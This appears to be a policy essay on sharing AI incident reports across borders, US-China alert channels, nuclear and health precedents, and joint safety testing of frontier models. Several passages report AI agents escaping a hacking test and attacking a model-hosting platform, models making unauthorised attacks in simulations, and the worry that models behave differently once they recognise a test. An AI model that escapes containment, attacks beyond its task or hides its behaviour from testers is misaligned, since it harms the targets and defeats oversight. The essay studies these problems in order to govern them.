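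The pilot would take reports from governments, businesses and other users of AI, including reports of near misses that no current law covers. This could reveal faults that look trivial in any one place. For example, 12 hospitals in six countries might notice the Californian company's model confusing two drugs with similar names, with a pharmacist catching the error every time. None of the hospitals would have an incident to report under the EU or Californian definition. Together, their reports would show a fault in the model and give the company a reason to fix it before a pharmacist misses an error.

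EconoTimes' *Wong Proposes Voluntary Pilot to Share Cross-Border AI Incident Reports* (2026) describes an exchange that would be voluntary and would respect security and commercial secrets. Norway and Finland promised expert talks on AI safety but set no timetable, and they did not say that anyone had accepted the proposal. Even if the pilot goes ahead, it would suit slow learning better than emergencies, for which governments need direct channels, such as one between Washington and Beijing.

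### Protecting the people who report

Wong took his model from aviation, where investigators study near misses as well as crashes. In December 1974 an airliner hit a mountain near Washington, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier a crew from another airline had misunderstood the same approach and narrowly missed the same mountain. That airline warned its own pilots, but the warning did not reach the crew that crashed.

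Partly in response, the US Federal Aviation Administration set up the Aviation Safety Reporting System in 1976. It asked the space agency NASA to run the system, so that pilots would not have to confess to the body that could punish them. A report goes through several steps:

1. A pilot, controller or mechanic describes what happened and gives a name and contact details on a separate strip of the form.
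2. NASA analysts read the report and may call the reporter with questions.
3. NASA returns the strip as proof of filing, keeps no copy of it, and removes details that could identify people or companies.
4. It puts reports into a public database and sends out warnings about urgent hazards.

The aviation authority cannot use the reports to punish anyone, unless they concern an accident or a crime. If it learns of a violation another way, it normally waives the penalty for a person who broke the rule unintentionally and reported it within ten days.

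Reports to the system rose from roughly 400 a month in its early years to around 8,000 a month by the late 2010s. Protection is only part of the reason, since air traffic also grew and filing became easier. Better evidence comes from Denmark, which in 2001 made reporting compulsory for aviation staff and protected those who reported from punishment. Reports from air traffic controllers rose from about 15 a year to more than 900 in the first year, far too fast for traffic growth to explain. Because Denmark introduced the duty and the protection together, the figures cannot show which mattered more, and they do not measure whether flying became safer.

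Removing identities works in aviation because there are many pilots and flights, but there are only a handful of frontier developers. If a report described an unnamed company's agents escaping from a hacking test and attacking a platform that hosts models, every specialist would know which company it was. Arnold and Llerena suggest letting companies combine and anonymise their reports, but a total drawn from five companies can still reveal a lot, especially if four of them deny having had an incident.

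Withholding the developer's name can also make a report useless. A hospital that reads about a model mixing up two drugs needs to know whether it uses that model. By contrast, an airline can learn from a warning that two runways are easily confused without knowing which crew nearly landed on the wrong one.

Developers also have different incentives from pilots. A pilot who reports a mistake mainly risks a penalty or losing their job, and the law can remove much of that risk. A developer also risks losing customers and investors, which no safe harbour can prevent. Legal protection could still encourage companies to report. OpenAI faced an investigation by California's attorney general after it publicly described its breach, and another company might decide to say less. But full immunity would also protect a company that had ignored warnings for months. Aviation excludes accidents and crimes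 from its protections, and an AI safe harbour could similarly cover near misses and leave serious harm open to investigation.

Aviation's reporting methods suit engineers at AI companies and organisations that use AI better than they suit the developers themselves. Engineers often see a problem first, and an independent body could take their reports without telling their employer who sent them, though in a small team the details might reveal who reported. Thousands of hospitals, banks and ministries use AI, so a scheme like Singapore's could remove their names and still publish the name of the model.

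## Direct alerts between governments

Incident reports usually go to a regulator and can take days, which is too slow for some events. After Hugging Face disclosed its breach, OpenAI took five days to say that the AI agents responsible were its own. If the agents had broken into a Chinese power company, officials in Beijing might have spent those five days wondering whether the US government was behind the attack. The US government could have told them within hours by sending a direct alert. Tsinghua CISS, a security studies centre in Beijing, cites the Hugging Face breach as a reason for the two governments to keep talking, and notes that an open-source Chinese model helped contain the agents.

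### Six questions for an alert channel

Governments that set up an alert channel have to answer six questions before they need it:

1. What triggers a message? Criteria for escalating incidents can help, but the governments must also decide whether a suspicion is enough. If they wait for proof, most warnings will come late.
2. Who may send it, and who receives it? If a head of government has to approve every message, the first one may wait overnight. A duty office that works around the clock can send a short notice on its own authority. It also has to reach the right people at the other end. Norway told Russia weeks ahead about a research rocket it launched in January 1995, but the notice never reached the Russian radar crews. They took the rocket for a possible American missile, and officers activated President Yeltsin's nuclear briefcase.
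3. How does the recipient know that the message is genuine? AI can imitate an official's voice and face, so a telephone call proves little. With a digital signature, the sender uses a secret key to compute a code from the exact text, and the recipient checks the code with a matching public key that the two sides exchanged in person. Changing one word makes the check fail. The signature shows who sent the message, but not whether it is true.
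4. What does it contain? A fixed form saves time and reduces translation errors. It should separate what the sender knows from what it suspects.
5. How fast must the other side answer? A duty officer can confirm receipt within minutes, while a useful reply may take hours or days.
6. What may neither side infer? The governments could agree that an alert is not an accusation, an admission of liability or a sign that the sender's other systems are unsafe. They cannot stop each other from drawing such conclusions privately, but they can promise not to use an alert as grounds for sanctions or military measures. They also need to agree that silence does not prove that nothing has happened.

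### The US-China channel

Donald Trump and Xi Jinping agreed in Beijing in May 2026 that their governments would hold talks on AI, according to the Chinese state news agency Xinhua (*China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI*, 2026). On 20 September the US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, proposed an alert system to Chinese officials in New York, but kept chip export controls out of the proposal (Stanciuc, *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China*, 2026). Xinhua mentioned talks on "AI-related issues" that day, but no alert system (*Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues*, 2026).

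Both governments announced an agreement after Xi's state visit to Washington later that week. ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes their statements, which are nearly identical. In them, the governments promise a dialogue on AI's risks and benefits and "a bilateral communication channel" for incidents. The White House referred to AI as "super intelligence", Trump's preferred name for it, and expected the next exchange by November, while the Chinese State Council referred to it as AI and expected the exchange in November.

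*US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (Stan, 2026) notes that the White House did not define "incident". The US and China also agreed to sign a memorandum on crisis communications between their armed forces, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel* (2026). An incident with a military AI system could plausibly fall under either the incident channel or the memorandum.

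Bessent gave a little more detail in a speech on 10 November, which The Straits Times covered in *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). He described a direct channel for the two countries to alert each other to serious incidents, and said the dialogue should prevent "a misunderstanding between our two systems". He also expected the two sides to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release. Two days later, EconoTimes' *U.S. and China Develop Direct Alert Channel for Superintelligence Incidents* (2026) described the channel as still under development.

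Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, the second day of the Asia-Pacific summit. Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed to keep humans involved in any major military action that uses AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). According to the Chinese account, *习近平会见美国总统特朗普* (杨 and 王, 2026), Xi called for closer coordination against AI risks and for keeping AI under human control. The two leaders also agreed to draw up an action plan for the relationship as a whole. Neither account mentions the incident channel or any result from the dialogue session due that month.

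The public statements therefore leave all six questions open, although they narrow the first. Bessent spoke of "serious" incidents. According to Stan, the American proposal in September covered incidents that threaten national security. *习近平同美国总统特朗普会谈* (李 and 颜, 2026) reports that Xi spoke at the White House of preventing the misuse of AI. These descriptions overlap, but they would lead to alerts about different incidents. A criminal who uses a model to attack a hospital is misusing it, but if an agent escapes from a test and attacks the same hospital, that may not count as misuse. In either case, an attack on one hospital may not threaten national security.

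The statements do not specify which offices would send and receive messages, nor do they cover authentication, message contents, reply times or inferences. Bessent and Vice-Premier He Lifeng led the September talks, but both mainly handle economic policy, and a finance ministry would be an odd choice to run an overnight emergency desk. The governments may have settled more in private, but companies need to know at least which office to call and what to report, or the office will have nothing to pass on.

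Other countries are unlikely to join the channel soon. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, said the dialogue must not "drift toward global governance", according to Stan. China's foreign ministry regards the UN as the main forum for governing AI but is willing to continue bilateral talks, Global Times reported in *China always participates in global AI governance with constructive, responsible attitude* (2026). The ministry in Nairobi would hear of an alert only if Washington or Beijing passed it on.

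### The Paris declaration

A wider group of governments and companies signed a declaration on AI safety in Paris on 9 November 2026. The Élysée published it as the *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026), and the full text is in the Dutch government's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026). Apart from plans for a shared repository of evaluation findings, the declaration's main provisions on information sharing concern early warning.

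The signatories committed to "information sharing, reporting and early warning systems" and said rapid alerts are essential to stop failures from spreading. They want these alerts to build on existing arrangements, including those for cybersecurity. This is sensible because national cyber emergency teams already have contacts and secure ways to exchange warnings.

The wording is weaker on what governments would share. The signatories "recognize the value" of agreeing on how to classify incidents and of sharing timely information about serious cyberattacks, loss of control over AI and "material precursor signals of serious harm", which could include near misses. But they set no deadline and name no office. On a joint arrangement, they see value only in "exploring whether a cooperation mechanism would help, and what its scope could be". A signatory that kept quiet about a stolen model would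 go against the spirit of the declaration but probably wouldn't break any specific promise.

Published lists of signatories differ. As of 10 November, the Dutch government listed nine governments, including Britain, Japan and Sierra Leone, and nine companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Microsoft. The Next Web counted six countries and ten companies in its November report on the signing. Neither the United States nor China has signed, so the declaration does not fill the gaps in the channel between them.

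### Nuclear and health alerts

The United States and the Soviet Union agreed in 1987 to open Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers in Washington and Moscow. Staff exchange written messages in fixed formats over dedicated lines, day and night. Under a 1988 agreement, each side gives at least 24 hours' notice of a long-range missile launch, including the launch area and the expected landing area. Most messages are routine. Under New START, a later arms treaty, the two sides exchanged more than 25,000 notifications between 2011 and early 2023, or nearly six a day.

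Routine messages keep the equipment working and the staff in practice, and they make any single message less alarming. *Before the first AI crisis, Washington and Beijing need a habit of talking* (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026) argues for regular contact of this kind on AI. The US-China channel could start with monthly test messages and notices of planned exercises, neither of which would reveal much.

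China and the United States have had a telephone link between their defence ministries since 2008. On 4 February 2023, after an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon, the Pentagon asked for a call between the two defence ministers. China refused, and later said that the United States had not created the right atmosphere for talks. The equipment worked, but whether to answer was a political decision. Requiring duty officers to confirm receipt without asking their superiors would make such a refusal less likely, but a government could still order them not to answer.

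The convention on early notification of nuclear accidents was a response to the Soviet Union's late warning about Chernobyl. A reactor there exploded early on 26 April 1986. Workers at a Swedish power station detected the fallout on the morning of 28 April, and the Soviet Union announced the accident that evening, nearly 68 hours after the explosion. Governments adopted the convention five months later. If an accident may send radioactive material across a border in amounts that matter for safety, the convention requires the state to notify the countries that may be affected, either directly or through the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). The state must give the time, place and nature of the accident "forthwith", then details such as the cause, the weather and the measured radiation.

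Under the convention, the state where an accident happens judges whether the release is serious enough to report. In autumn 2017, monitoring stations across Europe picked up a cloud of radioactive ruthenium. Researchers later traced it to the southern Urals, but Russia denied that there had been an accident. The doses in the rest of Europe were harmless, so even an honest government could have argued that it had no duty to notify anyone.

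The World Health Organization's International Health Regulations have a clearer trigger. Officials ask whether an outbreak is serious, whether it is unusual or unexpected, whether it could spread abroad, and whether it could lead to restrictions on travel or trade. If the answer to at least two of these questions is yes, the government must notify the WHO. The government has 48 hours to assess the event and another 24 to send the notice. The WHO can also pick up a report from elsewhere and ask the government to confirm it, and the government must give a first reply within 24 hours.

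The WHO used this power at the start of the Covid-19 pandemic. On 31 December 2019, its office in China noticed a public statement from Wuhan's health authorities about cases of pneumonia. The WHO asked for information on 1 January and received it on 3 January, later than the rules allow. The virus's genetic sequence, which other countries needed to develop tests, became public only on 11 January, more than a week after Chinese laboratories first obtained it. The deadline for the first reply did not secure the most useful information, and China faced no penalty.

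| Question | Risk reduction centres | Nuclear accident convention | Health regulations | US-China AI channel |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | events listed in treaties | a release that may matter for safety abroad | two of four questions, or one of a few listed diseases | "serious incidents", undefined |
| Sender | the two centres | a named national authority | a national contact office | not stated |
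| Authentication | dedicated lines | contacts registered with the IAEA | contacts registered with the WHO | not stated |
| Content | fixed formats | time, place and nature, then details | case numbers, laboratory results, countermeasures | not stated |
| Speed | depends on the event | "forthwith" | 24 hours after assessment | not stated |
| Limits on inference | no general rule | states can mark details as confidential | limits on travel and trade restrictions | not stated |

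The health regulations are the best template for the trigger and the deadlines, because officials can apply them before they know the cause, while the risk reduction centres better show how two rivals can run a channel. With either template, the recipient of an AI alert would still depend on the sender much more than the recipient of a nuclear or health alert does. Swedish workers could measure the fallout from Chernobyl, and doctors abroad can recognise a disease, but a stolen AI model leaves no trace that foreign monitoring stations can pick up.

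### A sample alert about a stolen model

Suppose that in March 2027 criminals copy the weights of the Californian company's model and offer them for sale online. Part of the copy passes through rented servers in China. The American duty office could send Beijing the messages below.

| When | Subject | Text or content |
|---|---|---|
| At once | Status | Real incident, not an exercise. First notice, 4 March, 12:00 UTC. Some details may prove wrong. |
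| At once | Event | Unknown persons copied the weights of a frontier model on 3 March and are offering them for sale. |
| At once | Certainty | We have confirmed the copying. We do not know who did it. |
| At once | Danger | Without its safeguards, the model can give substantial help in planning a biological attack. |
| At once | Link to the recipient | Part of the copy passed through servers in your country. We do not treat this as evidence against your government. |
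| At once | Request | Please confirm receipt within 30 minutes. Please ask hosting companies to block files that match the attached fingerprints and to keep their logs. |
| At once | Next message | We will write again by 18:00 UTC, even if we have nothing new. |
| Later | Developer | the company's name, once it has informed the public |
| Later | Method | how the thieves got in, once everyone who uses the same software has had time to repair the flaw |
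| Later | Outcome | corrections, arrests, and copies found or destroyed |
| Never | Model | the weights or any part of them |
| Never | Misuse | the requests and test methods that bring out the dangerous help |
| Never | Protection | the company's remaining defences, intelligence sources and users' data |

A fingerprint is a short code computed from a file. Hosting companies can use it to recognise an exact copy without having the model, and nobody can reconstruct the weights from it. But changing or encrypting the file changes the fingerprint, so competent thieves can avoid detection. The government sending the alert can name the company whose model was stolen later, because the recipient doesn't need the name to look for the files.

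Even this cautious message is risky, because Chinese officials who find the weights could keep them, and the United States could hardly check whether they had. The risk is tolerable in this example because the thieves are already offering the model to any buyer, including governments. If the theft were known only to the company and the United States, China would learn from the alert that a valuable copy had been stolen and how to recognise it. The United States would then probably leave out the fingerprints or send nothing. It would certainly hesitate if it suspected the Chinese state of the theft, since the alert would reveal that it had discovered it.

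### Whether alerts reveal weakness

A government that sends an alert reveals to a rival that something has failed, so it faces the same trade-off between transparency and security that makes states wary of arms inspectors. Former American officials have argued that AI safety talks give Washington useful insight into China's advances, risks and vulnerabilities, as Chow (2026) reported in *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests*. Chinese officials can read this argument too, which gives them a reason to share less.

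A government can also be punished for reporting a danger. South African scientists identified the Omicron variant of the coronavirus in November 2021, and their government reported it promptly. Within two days, Britain, the European Union and the United States moved to restrict travel from the region. The health regulations discourage restrictions that go further than the danger requires, but this did not protect South Africa. A promise not to punish the sender is probably the hardest part of any alert agreement to keep. In AI, the equivalent might be other governments banning a country's models soon after it reports a fault in one of them.

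How much an alert gives away depends on what the recipient can already see. If an American company's AI agents are attacking Chinese computers, China knows about the attack and will guess at the cause. Alerting China reveals that the company lost control of its agents, which is embarrassing, but may stop China from retaliating against the US government. An alert about a failure that stays inside a laboratory gives away more, because the rival would otherwise learn nothing of it. The two governments could therefore start with incidents whose effects have crossed the border, or are about to, and leave internal near misses to domestic regulators. They would lose some early warnings, but they might actually comply with this narrower duty.

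### Whether alerts can mislead

A government could falsely report a theft to make a rival waste time or shut down its own systems. It could also carry out a cyberattack and then report that an experimental agent had escaped. The second deception is more worrying because real agents have escaped, which would make the excuse plausible. A digital signature would not expose either deception, because it only confirms which government sent the message.

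The damage from a false alarm depends mostly on what the sender asks the recipient to do. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a real theft would do the recipient 50 points of harm, that the requested step would prevent all of it, and that the recipient thinks the alert is true with probability p. Acting is worthwhile when 50p is greater than the harm done by the step itself. Blocking a list of files does 1 point of harm, so the recipient should do it if p is above 2%. Shutting down a large data centre does 40 points of harm, so p would have to be above 80%. Senders should therefore request precautions that do little harm first, and support any request for drastic action with evidence the recipient can check for itself, such as the criminals' offer of sale.

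It is harder to deal with a government that attacks on purpose and then falsely claims its AI agent escaped. A government whose agent has really escaped should want to stop it, so the recipient can ask for the addresses of the computers the agent is using, a way to identify its traffic, and an immediate end to any access the sender still controls. If the sender lets the attack continue, it reveals that the excuse is false. But a government that stops the attack after stealing what it wanted may avoid detection, so the recipient should keep its own logs and continue to defend itself regardless of the alert.

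Hostile governments can already claim, through an embassy or at a press conference, that a deliberate intrusion was the work of an escaped AI agent, so a direct channel does not create that problem. The channel also produces a dated record of what each side claimed. If a government reports three escaped agents in a year, all of them in its rival's defence ministry, a fourth report will be hard to believe.

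## Joint testing of models by government institutes and outside auditors

A government that receives an alert or a company's report has to rely on the sender's account of what a model can do. Testing gives the government its own evidence without requiring the developer to hand over the weights. The model stays on the developer's computers while testers send it tasks and record what it does. The testers produce scores, transcripts and a written judgement, and can decide how widely to share each one.

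### One test, from agreement to publication

Suppose the Californian company lets Britain's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) test its new model in August, a month before release. The institute wants to check the company's findings that without safeguards the model gives substantial help with biological attacks, and that with safeguards it refuses nearly all requests for such help.

The developer and the institute first agree on which version of the model the institute will get, how long it will have access, what it may test and who will see the results. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) reports that developers usually grant this kind of access through one-off contracts whose terms outsiders rarely see. Developers can therefore influence what an assessor tests, when it tests and what it publishes.

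The terms of American testing are equally hard to see. In June 2026, OpenAI, Google and others were submitting models for US government review while the White House pressed Meta to sign up (Hale, *'We hope to sign the agreement soon'*, 2026). The administration finalised voluntary tests of hacking ability in August, but an official gave no immediate details of how it would report the results (Rozen, *US finalizes voluntary AI safety tests, White House official says*, 2026). It had still not published the testing framework on 10 September (CBS News, *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*, 2026). A foreign government told that a model has been through American testing cannot tell what the testers looked for.

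A government institute needs more access to a model than an ordinary customer has. If the filters stay on, a refusal may show only that the filters work, so the testers also need a version without them. UK AISI's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) describes a test in which the testers had one. Before OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, they gave it a hacking exercise to see whether it would attack targets outside the exercise. Another AI model simulated everything GPT-6 Astra interacted with, so its actions could not reach a real computer. GPT-6 Astra made unauthorised attacks more often than two earlier OpenAI models.

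By using a simulation, the institute avoided the risk of agents acting against real targets. Its agents did so in 10 of 122 runs of a July test that had open internet access and some filters off, according to UK AISI's *Incident Report*. However, a model that recognises a simulation may behave differently in it.

The company then reads the draft report. Brundage and colleagues would let it correct factual errors but not influence the conclusions. The company should point out if the institute tested an outdated version by mistake, but it should have to produce evidence if it wants "substantial help" softened to "some help".

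The final results would probably go out in several versions:

| Recipient | What it would probably receive |
|---|---|
| The company | everything, including the requests that got past its safeguards |
| British ministers and security agencies | the findings, with enough detail to prepare for misuse |
| Institutes in countries that share intelligence with Britain | the findings and perhaps the test methods |
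| Other partner institutes | the overall conclusion, perhaps only after release |
| The public | a summary without the biological details |

What to share with partners is the least settled part of joint testing. Adan, Guest and Araujo (2024), in *Key questions for the International Network of AI Safety Institutes*, think institutes should share some results, partly because only some of them can get access to models. But companies may refuse voluntary tests if they expect the results to be shared, and governments may withhold anything related to national security. Canada's institute has argued for being open about a test's purpose and method but withholding biological and hacking datasets and ways to bypass safeguards, according to UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026).

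### Washington asks for the first look

UK AISI's access also depends on the US government. Kelly (2026) reported in *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body* that in September 2026, Anthropic left the institute out of its pre-release testing for the first time. Anthropic said the model, Mythos 5.1, was available only to some American organisations.

Later that month Politico reported that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to keep new models from the institute until American officials had tested them. An official said this had been the policy for every new frontier model (Stan, *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests*, 2026). The aim was to secure American systems before partners received the models (Reuters, *White House Asks OpenAI, Anthropic To Hold Models From British Testers*, 2026).

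This reason has some merit, because a model that is good at finding software flaws gives an advantage to whoever has it first. But the delay could deprive the institute of most of the value of early testing. If American review lasts until the release date, British testers cannot warn the developer of a fault before customers encounter it.

The US administration dropped its request in October, according to a Telegraph report cited in The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (2026). On 1 December the institute published *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (UK AISI, 2026), having again tested OpenAI's models with their safeguards disabled. Nothing made public would prevent the US government from repeating the request.

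### The international network

Australia, Britain, Canada, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United States and the European Union formed the International Network of AI Safety Institutes in November 2024. In December 2025 the members met in San Diego and renamed it the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, with Britain as coordinator, according to Digital Watch's *Global network strengthens AI measurement and evaluation*. Their joint work is mostly on how to test models.

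They have run three joint exercises:

| Date | Leaders | Subject | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 2024 | United States, Britain, Singapore | one open model on school mathematics, reading and 14 languages | the institutes' scores differed by up to 9 points |
| February 2025 | Singapore, Japan, Britain | whether models follow safety rules in different languages | safe behaviour in up to about 99% of conversations |
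| July 2025 | Singapore, Britain | AI agents' handling of private data, fraud and hacking | much lower safety scores, and AI graders that often disagreed with people |

The February exercise aimed for a better shared way of testing models across many languages, according to *Improving international testing of foundation AI models* (2025), from Australia's Department of Industry. The United States is not on the list of participants in the July exercise.

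### Why institutes got different scores for the same model

In the first exercise, all three institutes tested Llama 3.1 405B, whose weights Meta had published. On a set of school mathematics problems, Singapore initially reported 89.9% correct answers, Britain 94.8% and the United States 96.4%. All three had shown the model eight worked examples and asked it to reason step by step, and Singapore and the United States had even used the same examples.

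The teams shared their code and logs to find the cause (International Network of AI Safety Institutes, 2024). They had used different software to extract the final answer from the model's text and had set different limits on the length of its reasoning. Singapore's corrected score was 96.2%. Its first result had implied an error rate more than two and a half times as high. A government that received only Singapore's first figure could not have detected the mistake.

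On a reading test there was no such mistake to fix. Some of its questions have no answer in the text, to see whether the model invents one. The institutes used the F1 score, which combines precision P (how much of the model's answer is right) and recall R (how much of the right answer the model gave):

F1 = 2PR / (P + R).

If half the words in an answer are right and no word of the correct answer is missing, precision (P) is 0.5, recall (R) is 1 and the F1 score is 67%. The British team measured a score of 73.3%, the Singaporean team 77.5% and the American team 82.7%. The American team told the model to reason before answering and spent longer improving its instructions, while the other two teams gave only basic instructions.

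If governments had agreed that any model scoring above 80% on some test was dangerous, these results would have led the United States to declare the model dangerous and Britain and Singapore to clear it. For a dangerous ability, the highest properly obtained score is probably the best guide, since a determined attacker will also try many ways of asking. The network's guidance, *International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science Best Practice* (NAAIMES, 2026), similarly advises that testers may adapt their instructions to each model if they want to know what it can do, though they should always grade answers in the same way.

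Agents are harder to test because they take many steps and use software tools. The data and fraud part of the third exercise covered about 1,500 tasks in nine languages. According to UK AISI's *International joint testing exercise*, in any language, one agent behaved safely in at most about 57% of tasks and the other in at most about 35%. These figures cannot be compared directly with the 99% for conversations because the models and topics differed.

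Two other AI models graded the agents' behaviour, and people checked the grades. The models' grades differed from the people's judgments in about 23% and 28% of cases, and were too lenient in most languages. An institute that relies on automatic grading could therefore report that an agent is safer than it is.

In the hacking tests, Britain, Australia and the EU's AI Office ran two open models with the same basic settings, then varied those settings. One model did worse when the testers increased the randomness of its output, while the other hardly changed. Doubling the amount of text the agents could process barely increased their successes. But faults in the test computers affected between 13% and 40% of the tasks the agents failed. Better agents might have worked around these faults, so the scores may understate what the models could do. This kind of error is worse than Singapore's, because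 a government could mistake a broken test for a safe model.

The exercises have improved methods more than they have informed governments about particular models. In the third exercise, the members did not name the models they tested, so a ministry could not use the scores to choose a model. Their July 2026 guidance covers only existing tests that are graded automatically. It does not cover how to interpret results. It also leaves out tests of safeguards and studies of how much a model helps a person carry out a task, the two things the institute would need for the biological findings. The members plan to work on agents next.

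Two members have produced a joint finding that others, such as a bank in any country, could act on. In July 2026, UK AISI and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), tested Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. According to *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (UK AISI and CAISI, 2026), the model's weights were due for publication by 27 July. The institutes found the model could attack small, poorly defended company networks by itself once it had been given access. In another test it never took full control of the target software, whereas leading American models did so in 20 of 41 tasks, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*.

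### What an outside auditor can conclude

The tests above examine models. Brundage and colleagues want private auditors to examine the whole company, including its security, its internal use of models and the way it makes safety decisions. They propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs), which tell readers how much confidence an audit deserves. Applied to the imagined company, they would work roughly like this:

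| Level | What the auditor relies on | What it could conclude | Feasible now? |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | tests of a particular system, and largely the company's own information | this version refused nearly all biological requests in testing | yes, at the best of current practice |
| AAL-2 | more internal records and interviews, and fewer of the company's statements | the company as a whole also manages the risk adequately, if its records are genuine | a near-term goal for leading developers |
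| AAL-3 | fewer assumptions still, across all relevant systems and processes | the same, with much less room for error or concealment | no |
| AAL-4 | enough evidence to rule out significant deception | the company is not hiding a failed test or a more dangerous model | no |

AAL-1 might satisfy a customer who mainly wants to know whether the product works as described. An insurer that covers the company against theft of its model would want at least AAL-2, because testing the model doesn't show who can copy it. A rival state deciding whether to limit its own AI would probably insist on AAL-4, which nobody can yet provide.

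Higher levels require auditors to see material such as training processes, the allocation of computing power and the minutes of safety decisions. Brundage and colleagues suggest showing the most sensitive items only to a few auditors, on the company's premises and under a strict confidentiality agreement. An AI system could also summarise material that outsiders may not read, though the auditors would then have to trust the summary. The company's board, and in some cases a regulator, would get the full report, while everyone else would get a redacted one. Deep access therefore doesn't guarantee that outsiders can check the report, as METR's redacted study of Anthropic showed.

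Audits also go out of date. If the company changes its filters in October, an August finding that they work may no longer hold. Brundage and colleagues propose that auditors state the assumptions behind each finding and withdraw the finding automatically if an assumption fails. A hospital in Nairobi would then need to know both what the finding was and whether it still stands.

### The planned repository of findings

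Under the Paris declaration of November 2026, signatories agreed to publish the non-sensitive findings of their evaluations in a standard format and to create a shared public repository. In the text published by the Dutch government, they suggest the repository could hold test results, risk assessments, benchmarking tools and protocols for red-teaming (attacking a model to find its weaknesses). They set no date and did not decide who would run the repository or who would judge what counts as sensitive.

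A standard format could prevent some confusion like that of 2024. Each entry would have to give the model's exact version, whether its filters were on, the instructions it received, any limits on its output and the grading method. With that information, a reader could have seen why the three reading scores differed.

Publishing the tests is riskier. Once public, the questions and answers can end up in the training data of later models and inflate those models' scores. The network's guidance recommends keeping questions or answers private to reduce this risk. The repository could instead hold complete results with a few sample questions, and release tests after institutes stop using them.

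The signatories think the network could help make results comparable and available to more countries. But according to the Dutch list, only four of the network's ten members had signed: Britain, Canada, France and Japan. Google is not among the companies listed. The repository could start with many findings from Britain and few from the United States, where most of the models are made.

### Who gets to check the results

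Countries without frontier developers can fairly complain that they contribute work and receive conclusions they cannot check. In the third exercise, Kenya supplied new tasks and tools, translated material into Kiswahili and graded results, but this did not give it early access to any American company's next model.

Technical skill alone doesn't solve the problem. *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, by Norwegian researchers at Simula, found that some of Anthropic's headline test results depended on the company's own test methods, large computing budgets or settings that outside users could not get. The researchers found similar practices across the industry, and considered Anthropic more forthcoming than OpenAI and Google on some points.

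Outsiders can still check some things. Anyone with enough computing power can test a model whose weights are public. After a closed model is released, Kenyan testers could use an ordinary account to see whether its safeguards work in Swahili. That matters more to local hospitals than how the model behaves without filters. The testers may also find faults that developers miss. In the 2024 exercise, Llama did much worse in Swahili and Yoruba than in English. To check claims that require special access, Kenya could send a specialist to work on a British test. The specialist could not bring the transcripts home, but could tell the ministry whether they supported the conclusion.

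Adan and colleagues propose formalising differences in access through three tiers of membership. Core members would have established institutes and strong cybersecurity, and would get full votes and access to all shared resources. Associate members, whose work on AI safety is still at an early stage, would join working groups and see some of the resources but have no vote. Companies, universities, international organisations and other governments could take part in particular projects as observers.

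Tiers would let a few institutes exchange sensitive methods without excluding everyone else from the network. But a country in a lower tier might never get the experience it needs to move up, because the most instructive material would stay in the top tier. Kenya, now an equal member with Britain, could even be moved down. Adan and colleagues suggest joint funding for members with few resources, which would help more if it also paid for staff exchanges.

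China is the hardest case for membership. It has frontier developers, so a network that excludes it cannot learn about their unreleased models from the people who test them. But members may not want to share their methods for bringing out a model's hidden abilities with a rival, since these methods could help the rival build stronger systems. Adan and colleagues propose admitting particular Chinese researchers or university centres, rather than the government, as associates or observers.

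The risk depends on what the members test together. A mathematics test on a public model reveals almost nothing that Chinese researchers don't already know, and they would be useful partners for tests in Mandarin. Tests for biological weapons are riskier, but Adan and colleagues would restrict those to countries that already share intelligence. Inviting Chinese researchers to exercises on open models therefore seems worth trying. The larger risk might be political, if the United States took part even less as a result.

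### Whether voluntary access softens reports

A developer that dislikes a report can refuse the next test. An institute that depends on voluntary access therefore has a reason to soften its wording, avoid the tests most likely to embarrass the developer, or leave out a finding.

Anthropic left UK AISI out of testing Mythos 5.1 soon after the institute had published critical findings about Mythos 5. There is no public evidence that this was such a punishment, despite the timing, and the White House's policy offers another explanation. eWeek's *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* points out that Mythos 5 had also been restricted to selected American organisations, yet the institute had been able to test it. American officials may have finished their review of Mythos 5 sooner.

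Anthropic reported severely harmful actions in about 30% of simulated runs with Mythos 5.1, down from roughly 80% with Mythos 5. Whatever the reason, the exclusion prevented the institute that had raised the alarm from checking this improvement before release.

There are good reasons to doubt that UK AISI routinely hides bad news. It reported that GPT-6 Astra attacked unauthorised targets more often than its predecessors, and it disclosed its own failure to contain agents in July. Developers also have something to lose by shutting testers out, because customers and journalists notice, as they did in September. But the institute could still be softening its findings in subtler ways, since nobody outside can compare the published reports with the drafts.

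An institute could make softened evaluations easier to detect by publishing the terms of access, fixing its list of tests before seeing any results, and recording every change a developer requested. A second institute could also repeat part of the test. Private auditors need stricter rules because the company they audit often pays them. Brundage and colleagues recommend that these auditors disclose financial ties, wait before moving between auditing and industry jobs, and answer to a body that audits their work.

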